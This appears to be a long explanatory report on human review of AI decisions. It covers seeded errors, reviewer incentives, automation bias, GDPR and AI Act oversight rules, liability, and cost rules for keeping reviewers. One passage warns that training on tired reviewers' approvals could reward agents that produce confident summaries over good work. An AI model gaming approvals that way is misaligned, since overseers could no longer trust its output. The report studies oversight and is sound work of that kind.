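Threats in baggage are rare, so airports use seeded errors to show them to screeners more often. A system called threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener flags it, the system reveals that the threat was artificial. EU rules require screeners who catch too few of these images to retrain and pass a test before they return to work, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). Screeners at the European airport in that study caught 88% of the images.

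That figure may overstate how many real weapons the screeners would catch, because a screener could score well by learning to spot bad editing. Fifty-one of the screeners rated a sample of 600 projected images, and judged about a third of all such images to be flawed or unrealistic. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and in others it lay on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. Such problems affected 65% of the images of loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those that showed a bag.

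Seeded errors can also help people find real targets. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students searched for the letter T among Ls, and one display in ten contained a T. When the researchers added 50 displays with known targets and feedback to 250 ordinary ones, the students caught more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, and false alarms remained rare.

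But the benefit was narrow. In a second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O, and improved mainly on the letter that appeared more often in the added displays. Eye tracking suggested that the added targets drew attention to similar shapes without making people inspect more of the display. If the same applies to code review, engineers at a company that seeds only missing refunds will improve mainly at finding missing refunds, so the company would have to keep varying the seeds.

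Other evidence is mixed. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases didn't improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce misses, including slowing people's responses and having them search in pairs. The only one that worked was giving people bursts of searches with common targets and feedback, which also produced more false alarms. Becker and colleagues list other methods that failed, such as using an eye tracker to show people which parts of the image they hadn't looked at.

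People will also lower their threshold if they think they are doing badly. Kunar and colleagues told some participants that they were missing about 40% of cancers and that most people missed 20%, regardless of their results. These participants then missed fewer cancers and raised more false alarms than people who got no feedback, with no significant change in d'. A hospital might accept that trade, but if a reviewer can't tell bad items from good ones, a lower threshold only makes them flag more of both.

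### Paying for attention

Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes the economic model behind Gérard Cachon's warning that motivating reviewers gets more expensive as the AI improves. He developed it with Hamsa Bastani. Checking takes effort, and the employer can't see how hard a reviewer works. If the employer pays for correct results, a reviewer who accepts all the AI's answers still gets paid almost every time. The employer may then rationally decide to accept the AI's occasional failures, or even to choose a less reliable AI that keeps reviewers alert.

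Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, give a more general version. Let p be the machine's error rate and e the reviewer's effort, from 0 to 1. In their simplest example, e is also the chance that the reviewer finds an error, and the effort costs the reviewer e²/2. With a bonus R for each correct result, the reviewer's gain from checking is

R × p × e − e²/2

This is largest when e = R × p. To get the reviewer to find half the machine's errors, an employer has to offer a bonus of 0.5/p dollars.

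| Machine's error rate | Bonus for each correct result | Cost to the reviewer of checking one item |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5 | 12.5 cents |
| 1% | $50 | 12.5 cents |
| 0.1% | $500 | 12.5 cents |

The bonus is so much larger than the cost of checking because the employer pays it on every correct item, including those that needed no correction. Yin and colleagues prove that the required payment grows without limit under any scheme that depends only on how many results are correct. Random spot checks don't solve the problem, because the machine already got nearly every checked item right.

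Seeded errors do solve this problem in the model. The employer makes the machine's answer wrong on a small share of items and pays a bonus only when the reviewer corrects one of them. If 5% of items are seeded and the bonus is $10, the reviewer again does best by putting in enough effort to find half the errors. The bonuses then average 25 cents an item, however rarely the machine fails on its own. An airport that seeds weapons could use the results to set pay as well as to decide who needs training.

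The scheme works only if reviewers can't recognise the seeded mistakes. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing real mistakes the machine has made, since these look natural, but an employer with a very good machine may not have many.

There is less evidence from real workplaces than there is theory. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes Ethan Mollick's account of an experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to judge job applicants' mathematical ability. Mollick says recruiters with a high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with a low-quality AI or none. But many reviewers care about more than their pay. Kunar and colleagues cite research suggesting that the loss of vigilance often seen in laboratories may not occur among people who read mammograms for a living, perhaps because finding a cancer matters to them.

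Wharton also recommends machines that are predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know where to look for errors. That would help with the problem Xu and colleagues ran into, where neither people nor the model could tell which of the model's answers needed correcting.

### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

Reviewers who see the machine's answer first tend to stay close to it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested ways to prevent this with 199 people recruited online. Participants picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in pictures of meals, then chose a replacement. A simulated AI suggested answers and explained them, but misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the pictures.

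Some participants saw the suggestion at once. Others had to make their own choice first, ask for the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. Psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing, because they are meant to make people think before they accept an answer.

| How people worked | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Right ingredient overall |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 49% | 42% |
| AI's suggestion shown at once | 8% | 56% |
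| With cognitive forcing | 27% | 57% |

Forcing recovered nearly half of the accuracy people lost by following the AI's mistakes, but it made almost no difference to overall accuracy. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people who saw its suggestion at once were right about 72% of the time, compared with 67% for those in the forcing groups. Forcing apparently made people more willing to reject good suggestions as well as bad ones. People also gave the lowest ratings to the designs that most reduced their reliance on the AI's mistakes, so a company may find it harder to get its staff to use them.

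A trial published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026 found no benefit from having physicians form their own view before seeing an AI's answer. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) reports that 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI's help while the researchers lowered its reliability in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Just one physician in eight mentioned the decline unprompted, and three in eight reported it in answer to a direct question. In the last stage, physicians who had formed their own view first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

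The AI was wrong about every sound in that last stage, so the physicians could be right only by rejecting its answer, and they did so more often than not. The researchers also deliberately mismatched what the physicians heard and what they saw, which may have confused both groups. The trial had only 48 physicians, so the 13-point gap could be due to chance. Of those physicians, 38% were still in training. The trial gives no reason to think judging first is harmful, but an organisation shouldn't assume it works.

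In both experiments, people could change their verdicts after seeing the AI's, so the heart-sound trial isn't evidence against using a fixed rule to combine the reviewer's first verdict with the AI's.

### Graders who correct an AI

Knowing a judgment came from an AI can also affect how far people correct it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), 1,339 Greek teachers each reviewed a piece of student work that had already been marked 5 out of 10. A list showed which of the student's five answers were correct. Some teachers saw work with four correct answers, which deserved an 8, and others saw work with one correct answer, which deserved a 2. The researchers told half of the teachers that a colleague had given the mark and the other half that an AI had.

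When the mark was too low, teachers' own marks were on average 1.4 points from the fair one if they thought a colleague had given the 5, and 1.6 points if they thought an AI had. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, their distance from the fair mark was 22% larger under the AI label. When the mark was too high, the label made no significant difference. Goulas and colleagues think the teachers took harshness as a sign of competence.

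The suggested mark influenced the teachers more than the label saying who had given it. The fair mark was three points from the suggested one, and the teachers only had to count the correct answers. Yet their marks were off by 1.4 to 1.9 points on average, whoever had supposedly suggested the first mark. Some teachers may have had a different idea of what was fair, since several commented that marks should take account of illness or family circumstances. Where that wasn't the reason, an organisation should be able to repair the failure, because the teachers had all the information they needed. A school could hide the suggested mark until the teacher has entered their own, although the experiment didn't test this.

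If other reviewers behave the same way, people whom a machine wrongly rejects have the most to lose. A bank employee might correct a machine's overly lenient decisions as readily as a colleague's, but overturn fewer of the machine's unfair refusals than of the colleague's.

### Training and the loss of skill

Training can help people who don't know what to look for. In experiments on improving the detection of synthetic faces, people reached 62.2% accuracy, but even that would be of little use to a bank. If 10 of 1,000 applications were fake, employees with that accuracy on both fake and genuine applications would flag about 6 impostors and 374 honest applicants.

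Training on synthetic faces usually teaches people to look for visible flaws, such as mismatched earrings or a distorted background. It won't help with faces like those in Pehlivanoglu and colleagues' experiment, which had no such flaws. A detector recognised those faces by traces that people may be unable to see. As image generators improve, fewer faces will have the flaws that trainees have learned to recognise.

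Other reviewers once had the skill and are losing it. A 2025 study measured doctors' detection rate in colonoscopies performed without AI, before and after they began using AI in their work. The rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as a change in the patients, but the drop is what one would expect if the doctors had stopped practising the skill.

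Doctors' loss of skill is easy to overlook while the AI is working. An analysis of 43 clinical trials found that AI-assisted colonoscopies detect more polyps than conventional ones, according to Knowable Magazine. A hospital's overall results could therefore improve even as its doctors became less able to work without the AI or notice what it misses.

The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* compares such doctors with pilots, who must regularly fly without the autopilot. It recommends that employers require similar practice from anyone who supervises an AI, because people who only intend to practice will skip it when they are busy. Practice on real patients would mean giving some of them a less effective procedure, so hospitals might do better with recordings of past cases. The outcomes of those cases are already known, so the hospital could also measure whether each doctor's catch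 rate was falling.

### A redesigned job

Mitchell and colleagues have collected proposals for keeping people effective when they oversee AI agents. They sort the proposals into six groups and recommend using several together.

| Group | Examples | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | Reviewers record their own view first, or say what evidence would change their mind | Following the machine |
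| Decision design | Only actions that need judgment require approval; related actions arrive as a batch; software checks the rest | Too many requests |
| Monitoring | The organisation seeds errors and tracks whether reviews get shorter while approvals stay the same | Unnoticed decline |
| Training | Reviewers regularly work without AI and learn to tell fluent answers from correct ones | Loss of skill |
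| Scheduling | Reviewers take breaks, rotate between tasks and share long ones | Fatigue |
| Role design | Reviewers have the right expertise, don't gain from approving and have no targets for volume | Poor incentives |

The proposals draw on research in several fields, but nobody has tested them together. Some also have drawbacks. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance. Reviewers who know the company times them on each item can leave a page open while they do something else. Breaks and rotation require more reviewers, but at the company that He and colleagues studied, each reviewer had about twice as many changes to review as before.

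Leaving a tired reviewer in place may also make later versions of an agent worse, because companies often treat people's approvals as a sign that the agent has done well and may train on them. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if reviewers approve whatever is confident and easy to skim, training will favour agents that produce confident summaries over agents that do good work. They describe this as a risk and don't show that it has happened.

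### Failures that better conditions can't repair

Every remedy above assumes that looking carefully at an item helps the reviewer judge it. Yin and colleagues make this assumption explicit in their model, where a reviewer who makes full effort always finds the error. If no amount of effort helps a bank employee recognise a synthetic face, a bonus for catching seeded fakes gives the employee no reason to look harder, because doing so doesn't make the bonus more likely. Resting the employee, or having them record a verdict before seeing the detector's score, doesn't help either, because they would still be guessing.

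Seeded errors, fewer approvals and protected time are worth trying with the engineer, however. Participants in the experiment with silent defects fixed far more of them after seeing their earlier results, so they could probably have found many of those they had missed. The radiologists who followed a fictitious AI product's wrong ratings could also read mammograms well, and might have done better if they had recorded their own ratings before seeing the product's.

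Whether the editor can become useful again depends on what people submit. Some readers recognise AI-written articles almost perfectly, so a magazine whose editor can't could hire someone who can, or perhaps train the editor. But a short poem or a two-sentence biography may contain too little evidence for anyone to tell whether AI wrote it.

An organisation can find out which case it faces by testing reviewers under better conditions than they have at work. It can show them a set of items, half of them bad, let them take as long as they like, hide the machine's verdict and teach them from examples first. If their d' is well above zero in the test but close to zero at work, the working conditions are the problem. If it stays close to zero in a test with enough items to measure it precisely, a bank whose reviewers compare photographs should spend its money on different evidence, such as a visit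 to a branch with the original document, instead of on bonuses and breaks for the reviewers.

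## What law and liability require of human review

A bank that finds its reviewers are guessing may not be free to remove them. EU law restricts some decisions that no person has meaningfully considered, and UK law sets conditions on such decisions. The bank can also be liable for a wrong decision whether or not anyone reviewed it.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the restriction on solely automated decisions to a 1978 French law that barred courts from relying solely on automated processing for decisions that assessed someone's behaviour. The modern version is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018. It covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal effects for someone or affect them in a similarly significant way, such as the automatic refusal of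 an online credit application.

An organisation may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. In those cases, the law requires a human to intervene only if the person asks for it after the decision.

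In 2017, the EU's data protection authorities adopted guidelines that explain what "solely" means in Article 22. Human involvement counts only if it is more than a token gesture and the person has the authority and competence to change the decision. If a reviewer approves whatever the machine proposes, Article 22 still applies.

A reviewer who guesses and often overrules the machine is harder to classify. Their guesses change more results than a skilled reviewer who usually agrees with an accurate machine, so the decision isn't literally automated. They would probably fail on competence, but neither Article 22 nor the guidelines set a minimum catch rate. A regulator would have to decide whether someone is competent if they follow the procedure faithfully but can't tell an impostor from a customer.

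When the bank matches an applicant's face to an identity document, it uses biometric data, which the GDPR treats as specially sensitive. A solely automated decision may use such data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. Consent must be freely given, so a bank that relied on it would probably have to offer applicants another route, such as visiting a branch.

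### The SCHUFA ruling

The CJEU, the EU's highest court, decided *OQ v Land Hessen* in 2023. The case is better known as the SCHUFA ruling, after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

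The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused almost every applicant whose score was too low. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the woman couldn't have demanded an explanation from SCHUFA, and the lender couldn't have given her one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

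An organisation therefore can't avoid Article 22 just by having an employee sign off on a score that nearly always determines the outcome. But the test measures how much the score influences the outcome, and a high rate of agreement can mean either that employees don't check the score or that they check it carefully and it is usually right.

The ruling covers the machine's accuracy in more detail than the reviewer's. If a country authorises automated decisions by law, that law must require appropriate statistical methods and measures that minimise errors. Rijo reports that in a separate case in February 2025, the same court held that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. An organisation that considers these a trade secret must submit that claim to an authority or a court instead of refusing to answer. The company must therefore give reasons even if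 no person made the decision, which partly answers the objection that a machine can't owe anyone an explanation.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaching Article 22 of the GDPR and its rules on informing people, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's software had suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and drivers whose ratings stayed low could lose their accounts permanently. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that 171 French drivers had complained. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said a human should have reviewed the decisions first.

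*Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) reports that nobody reviewed Uber's driver deactivations between 2018 and 2022, so the regulator didn't have to decide how good a review has to be. Uber has appealed.

### The UK's more permissive rules

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with four new articles, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. An organisation may now make significant decisions automatically if it tells people about them and lets them respond, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Stricter conditions still apply to sensitive data, including the biometric data a bank uses to match faces.

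Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, explained the phrase in draft guidance in March 2026. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) expects the person involved to:

- assess the decision at a point where this can still affect the outcome;
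- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- have suitable training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

Human reviewers should check every decision before the organisation applies it to anyone. Occasional spot checks don't count as human review, because they leave the other decisions unchecked. Designing the system doesn't count either.

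A reviewer who performs at chance could meet most of the ICO's draft criteria for meaningful review by having full authority, attending the training, looking at all the data and changing half the outcomes. In its report on recruitment, the ICO also asks for "competence" to alter a decision, but nothing in the draft criteria requires an employer to measure it, so an organisation could document a review as meaningful even if it catches no errors.

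The guidance also affects organisations that want people to set rules and audit results instead of judging single cases. The ICO would treat their decisions as solely automated because people wouldn't be involved in each one. It makes an exception for simple rules. If a business decides which payment cards to accept and software applies that choice, the business made the decision. But the decision is automated when a lettings platform's software evaluates a tenant's history and refuses them a property. By that reasoning, a bank's fixed limit on transfers from new accounts would be a human decision, but its detector's classification of a face would not.

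This classification still lets the bank remove the reviewer, but it requires the bank to provide the safeguards and meet the conditions on biometric data that it might otherwise have avoided by keeping a token reviewer.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates the systems themselves. Article 14 requires makers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and public administration, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text. Overseers must be able to:

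- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- stop the system safely.

Organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

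None of this requires a person to approve each item. Supervision by someone who can halt the system could satisfy Article 14 if that were enough to control the risks. The Act requires only awareness of automation bias, which an on-screen warning might provide without changing how anyone decides. The radiologists who followed wrong ratings from a fictitious AI product might have done the same after reading such a warning.

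A reviewer who does no better than chance might still comply, depending on how regulators test for effectiveness. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether oversight works. A reviewer who has a manual, a training certificate and a stop button but can't recognise a bad output could pass the checklist but would fail the experiment, because oversight under Article 14 is meant to prevent or minimise harm.

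The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, in which a system picks a person out of many, usually at a distance and without their active involvement. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, although a wrong match can do serious harm in those fields.

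Two reviewers help only if they can tell a right match from a wrong one. Suppose a system reports 1,000 matches, of which 100 are wrong, and two reviewers each confirm half at random. Both confirm 225 of the right matches and 25 of the wrong ones. The organisation then acts on 250 matches instead of 1,000, but one in ten is still wrong.

As of December 2026, Article 14 doesn't yet oblige anyone to keep a reviewer. These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but the EU postponed them. The amending regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), sets start dates of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by those dates fall under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, although those meant for public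 authorities must comply by August 2030.

It may never apply to the bank, the magazine or the software company. The Act's list of high-risk uses leaves out systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity and systems that detect financial fraud. It doesn't mention checking magazine submissions or ordinary code changes.

### Who pays for a mistake

Complying with these rules doesn't settle who compensates people harmed by a wrong decision. They could bring a claim against the reviewer, the organisation that used the machine or the company that made it.

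| Who might pay | What the claimant generally has to show | What changes if the reviewer is at chance |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | The reviewer was careless, and this caused the harm | More care might not have prevented the harm |
| Organisation | An employee was careless, the organisation chose a careless process, or it broke a legal duty | The review is a weak defence, and its record may count against the organisation |
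| Maker | A defect in the product caused a kind of damage that the law covers | The maker still owes the full amount for a defect that the reviewer missed |

Claims against reviewers can fail on causation. In *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital*, an English case from the late 1960s, a casualty doctor sent a vomiting man home without examining him, and the man died of arsenic poisoning. The court found the doctor negligent, but the hospital didn't have to pay because treatment would have come too late to save him.

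A bank employee who approves a synthetic face without looking could have the same defence. Civil courts generally ask what would probably have happened if the employee had looked. Students who looked at such faces flagged 31% of them, and an employee who would have done no better would probably have let the impostor in anyway. It is therefore harder to show that a reviewer's carelessness made a difference when the reviewer is bad at the task.

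The claimant can instead argue that the bank was careless to rely on such a check. The bank's own tests could then hurt its case by showing that it knew the check didn't work. That gives organisations a reason not to test their reviewers, at least until courts treat the failure to test as careless too. In any case, employers usually have to pay for their employees' negligence at work. The CJEU ruled in 2024 that an organisation can't escape a GDPR compensation claim just by blaming someone who acted under its authority.

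The ICO similarly warned in October 2026 that companies remain responsible for protecting personal data even when an AI system acts autonomously (Hodge, 2026, *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO*).

Makers face stricter liability under the EU's Product Liability Directive of 2024, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The directive explicitly counts software as a product. A person injured by a defective product doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless, and a third party's mistake doesn't reduce what the maker owes. If a hospital's reviewer misses a defective AI system's error, the injured patient can still claim full compensation from the maker, which may then try to recover part of it from the hospital.

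Instructions telling users to have a person check every result may not be enough to show that a system was safe, because courts have to consider how people can be expected to use a product. The AI Act itself describes over-reliance as a possible tendency, so a maker could hardly call it unforeseeable. The instructions are an even weaker defense if the maker knew that people can't detect the errors in question.

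The Directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files, but not purely financial losses. It would therefore not compensate an honest applicant whom the bank refused, or a writer whose story the magazine rejected. It matters most for products such as medical devices. The American Medical Association has said since 2019 that developers of autonomous diagnostic systems should accept liability for misdiagnoses and insure themselves against it.

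### Software that nobody reviewed

The Directive makes no exception for code that no person wrote or read. A company such as StrongDM, whose engineers neither write nor read code, would still be liable for a defect in software it sold in the EU. If that software included a free component made by volunteers, the volunteers would generally be exempt from liability, but the company would not.

A maker can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time. This defence depends on what could have been discovered, so a company that skipped review can't rely on it if a competent engineer, or a better machine, would have found the defect. An engineer's approval wouldn't help either, because this kind of liability doesn't depend on how careful the maker was.

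Most buyers of products like StrongDM's are businesses, and the Directive doesn't cover their losses. They have to rely on their contracts, which often cap what the seller owes. A business that suffers a break-in may also have to compensate its own customers if it failed to protect their data. There is usually a company to sue, so the legal gap for unreviewed software is mostly in how much the injured party can recover.

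### Whether accountability needs a signature

A company can be held accountable for what its automated systems do even if no person has signed off, though people who want to keep the reviewer often assume otherwise. Uber had no reviewer for its deactivations and received one of the largest fines in the history of the GDPR. Air Canada had no reviewer for its website's chatbot, which wrongly told a grieving customer that he could claim a reduced fare after his trip. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024 and ordered the airline to compensate him.

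UK banks may have to pay for fraud even when they weren't careless. Since October 2024, they have generally had to reimburse people tricked into sending money to fraudsters, up to £85,000 per claim. The bank that receives the money bears half the cost. A bank that opens an account for an impostor therefore pays for much of the fraud that follows, whether a person or software approved the impostor's face. This gives the bank a reason to choose whichever check works best.

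A reviewer's signature can also put the blame on the wrong person, because the reviewer may have been unable to prevent the harm. Elish calls this a moral crumple zone.

Defenders of the signature can reply that a fine falls on shareholders and may change nobody's behaviour, whereas a doctor who signs can lose their licence. That is a good reason to hold individuals responsible, but those individuals need not be the people who judge single items. British banks must already assign each important area of business to a named senior manager. The financial regulator can punish that manager for a breach in their area if they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Unlike the employee comparing the faces, that manager can change how the bank checks applicants.

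### The British prime minister's call for human control

On 30 November 2026, the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems. He was responding mainly to the prospect of AI that improves itself without human direction. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails. The first is that AI does what people want and that "we can tell when it is going wrong and step in". The others are openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI is a force for good. Burnham told a parliamentary committee that there has to be "control at every level" (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

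The statement doesn't specify which people should have this control, or whether they must approve decisions or only be able to stop the system. Noticing a fault and stepping in sounds more like supervision than approving each item. Burnham is very unlikely to have meant that a person must approve every important decision, since his country's law has allowed many such decisions to be automated since February. The statement also doesn't specify how many faults the supervisor must notice, how quickly they must act, or who is liable if they fail.

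A reviewer who does no better than chance can't give the assurance that "we can tell when it is going wrong." The government's own AI Security Institute doubts that people will always be able to tell with advanced AI. In a letter that Burnham read to the committee, it warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami.

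## Tests and thresholds for removing a reviewer

Where the law allows a choice, an organisation can decide whether to keep a reviewer by comparing what the reviewer saves with what the reviewer costs. This takes only a few numbers, though some are hard to measure.

### The expected-cost rule

Suppose a machine checker judges every item first, and a reviewer then looks at the items it has passed. Without the reviewer, all of those items go through. When the reviewer stops a bad item, the organisation avoids the cost of a miss. When the reviewer stops a good one, it pays the cost of a wrong rejection. Every review also costs something, whatever the verdict. So the reviewer is worth keeping if

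bad share × catch rate × cost of a miss > good share × false-alarm rate × cost of a wrong rejection + cost of a review

The shares and rates here apply only to items that the machine has passed. A bank employee might catch 40% of all impostors but only 10% of those who fool the detector, and then the 10% is the figure to use. (ExpertTest and the coincident-failure ratio are ways to measure this overlap.)

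A catch also counts only if somebody then stops the bad item. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model read the records of 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 31% of the runs, something flagged that the work had gone wrong, but no response removed the error. Counting warnings can therefore overstate how much a checker prevents. The study doesn't show that warnings are useless, because its sample leaves out any run that a warning saved.

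### Why a reviewer at chance is never the best choice

If a reviewer at chance flags a share q of the items, good and bad alike, the reviewer's net value per item is

q × (bad share × cost of a miss − good share × cost of a wrong rejection) − cost of a review

If the part in brackets is zero or negative, blocking items at random gains nothing, and the organisation does at least as well by letting everything through. If it is positive, the value of random blocking rises with q, so the organisation does best by raising q to 100%, which doesn't require anyone to look at the items. Either way, some policy without the reviewer does at least as well, and strictly better if reviews cost anything.

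For a bank, blocking everything would mean asking every applicant to visit a branch instead of opening accounts over video. If impostors do so much damage that rejecting half the applicants at random would save money, the bank shouldn't be opening accounts over video.

The argument for removing a reviewer holds only if the reviewer does no better than chance on every group of items the organisation can identify in advance. A reviewer who guesses on most videos but judges dark ones well should keep reviewing the dark ones.

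### A worked example

A bank receives 10,000 applications, of which 2% come from impostors. Its detector misses 10% of the impostors and wrongly flags 1% of the honest applicants, so it passes 20 impostors and 9,702 honest people. A missed impostor costs the bank $10,000, a wrong rejection $50 and a review $5. The table shows what three reviewers would be worth.

| Catch rate / false-alarm rate | Losses avoided | Cost of wrong rejections | Cost of reviews | Net value |
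|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | $100,000 | $242,550 | $48,610 | −$191,160 |
| 50% / 25% | $100,000 | $121,275 | $48,610 | −$69,885 |
| 40% / 2% | $80,000 | $9,702 | $48,610 | $21,688 |

The reviewer at chance loses the bank about $191,000. The second reviewer, who has the same rates as the students who judged manipulated videos, is better than chance but still loses the bank about $70,000. Even if reviews were free, a reviewer in this example would have to flag impostors at least 2.4 times as often as honest applicants to be worth having. The third reviewer catches fewer impostors than the other two but gains the bank about $22,000, because they seldom reject honest applicants.

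The best choice depends heavily on the cost of a miss.

| Cost of a miss | Reviewer at chance (50% / 50%) | Better reviewer (40% / 2%) | Block everything | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | −$281,000 | −$50,000 | −$465,000 | No reviewer |
| $5,000 | −$241,000 | −$18,000 | −$385,000 | No reviewer |
| $10,000 | −$191,000 | $22,000 | −$285,000 | Better reviewer |
| $25,000 | −$41,000 | $142,000 | $15,000 | Better reviewer |
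| $50,000 | $209,000 | $342,000 | $515,000 | Block everything |

The better reviewer breaks even when a miss costs about $7,300. If a miss costs more than about $35,600, the bank would do better to block everything, because this reviewer still lets 12 of the 20 impostors through. The reviewer at chance is better than no reviewer only when a miss costs more than about $29,100, and at that cost blocking everything would already gain the bank about $97,000.

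A better detector can make a good reviewer cost more than they save, even if the reviewer's skill stays the same. If the detector's miss rate fell from 10% to 5%, only 10 impostors would reach the reviewer, and keeping the reviewer would then lose the bank about $18,000.

The bank can also apply the rule to groups of applications. Suppose half of the 20 missed impostors are in the tenth of passed applications that the detector scored as most suspicious. Reviewing only that tenth gains about $34,000, which is more than reviewing everything, because reviewing the rest loses about $12,000.

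### Whose costs count

The $50 for a wrong rejection counts only the bank's loss, but an honest applicant who can't open an account may lose far more. If their combined loss is $500, using the better reviewer goes from a gain of $22,000 to a loss of about $66,000. Counting applicants' losses strengthens the case against a second check that can only reject people.

Valuing each honest applicant at $500 instead of the bank's $50 also strengthens the case for letting someone reconsider the machine's rejections. The detector flags 180 impostors and 98 honest applicants. At $50 each, releasing all 98 would save the bank only $4,900, while releasing one impostor by mistake would cost $10,000, so on its own figures the bank should never reconsider a rejection. At $500 each, releasing the 98 would save $49,000, which could pay for appeals in which people bring their documents to a branch.

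The rule also leaves out benefits that don't depend on the reviewer's verdict, such as what engineers learn by reading each other's code. An organisation can put a price on these benefits and subtract it from the cost of a review, which at least forces it to state what it thinks they are worth.

### Measuring the rates

If a miss costs $10,000 and the false-alarm rate is 2%, the reviewer needs a catch rate of at least 29%. To test this, the bank can seed impostors that its detector is known to miss. If the reviewer catches 20 of 50, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 28% to 54%, so the test is inconclusive. If they catch 40 of 100, the range narrows to 31% to 50%, and its low end is just above the threshold.

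The false-alarm rate needs as much care. At a catch rate of 40%, the reviewer's gain disappears if they wrongly reject 6.5% of honest applicants instead of 2%. This rate is easier to measure because honest applicants are plentiful, but only if the bank later checks whether rejected applicants were honest.

### The Alternative Annotator Test

Seeding works only if somebody knows the right answers. Researchers often have people label texts or images for which no independent answer exists, such as how persuasive an argument is, and would like a language model to do it instead. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test for deciding when this is justified. (An annotator is a person who labels items, as a reviewer does when giving a verdict.)

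The test needs at least three annotators who have labelled the same items. It leaves out one annotator at a time and compares that person with the model, using the remaining annotators as the standard. If the left-out annotator calls an item good while the model and both remaining annotators call it bad, the model wins that item. If the model and the left-out annotator agree equally well with the others, both get credit.

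For each annotator, the null hypothesis is that the model does worse by at least a set margin. The alternative is

model's share of wins and ties > annotator's share of wins and ties − ε

The margin ε makes some allowance for the model's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 for other skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. The margin is largest for experts because their time costs the most, so the test allows the largest loss of quality when the model would replace the best annotators.

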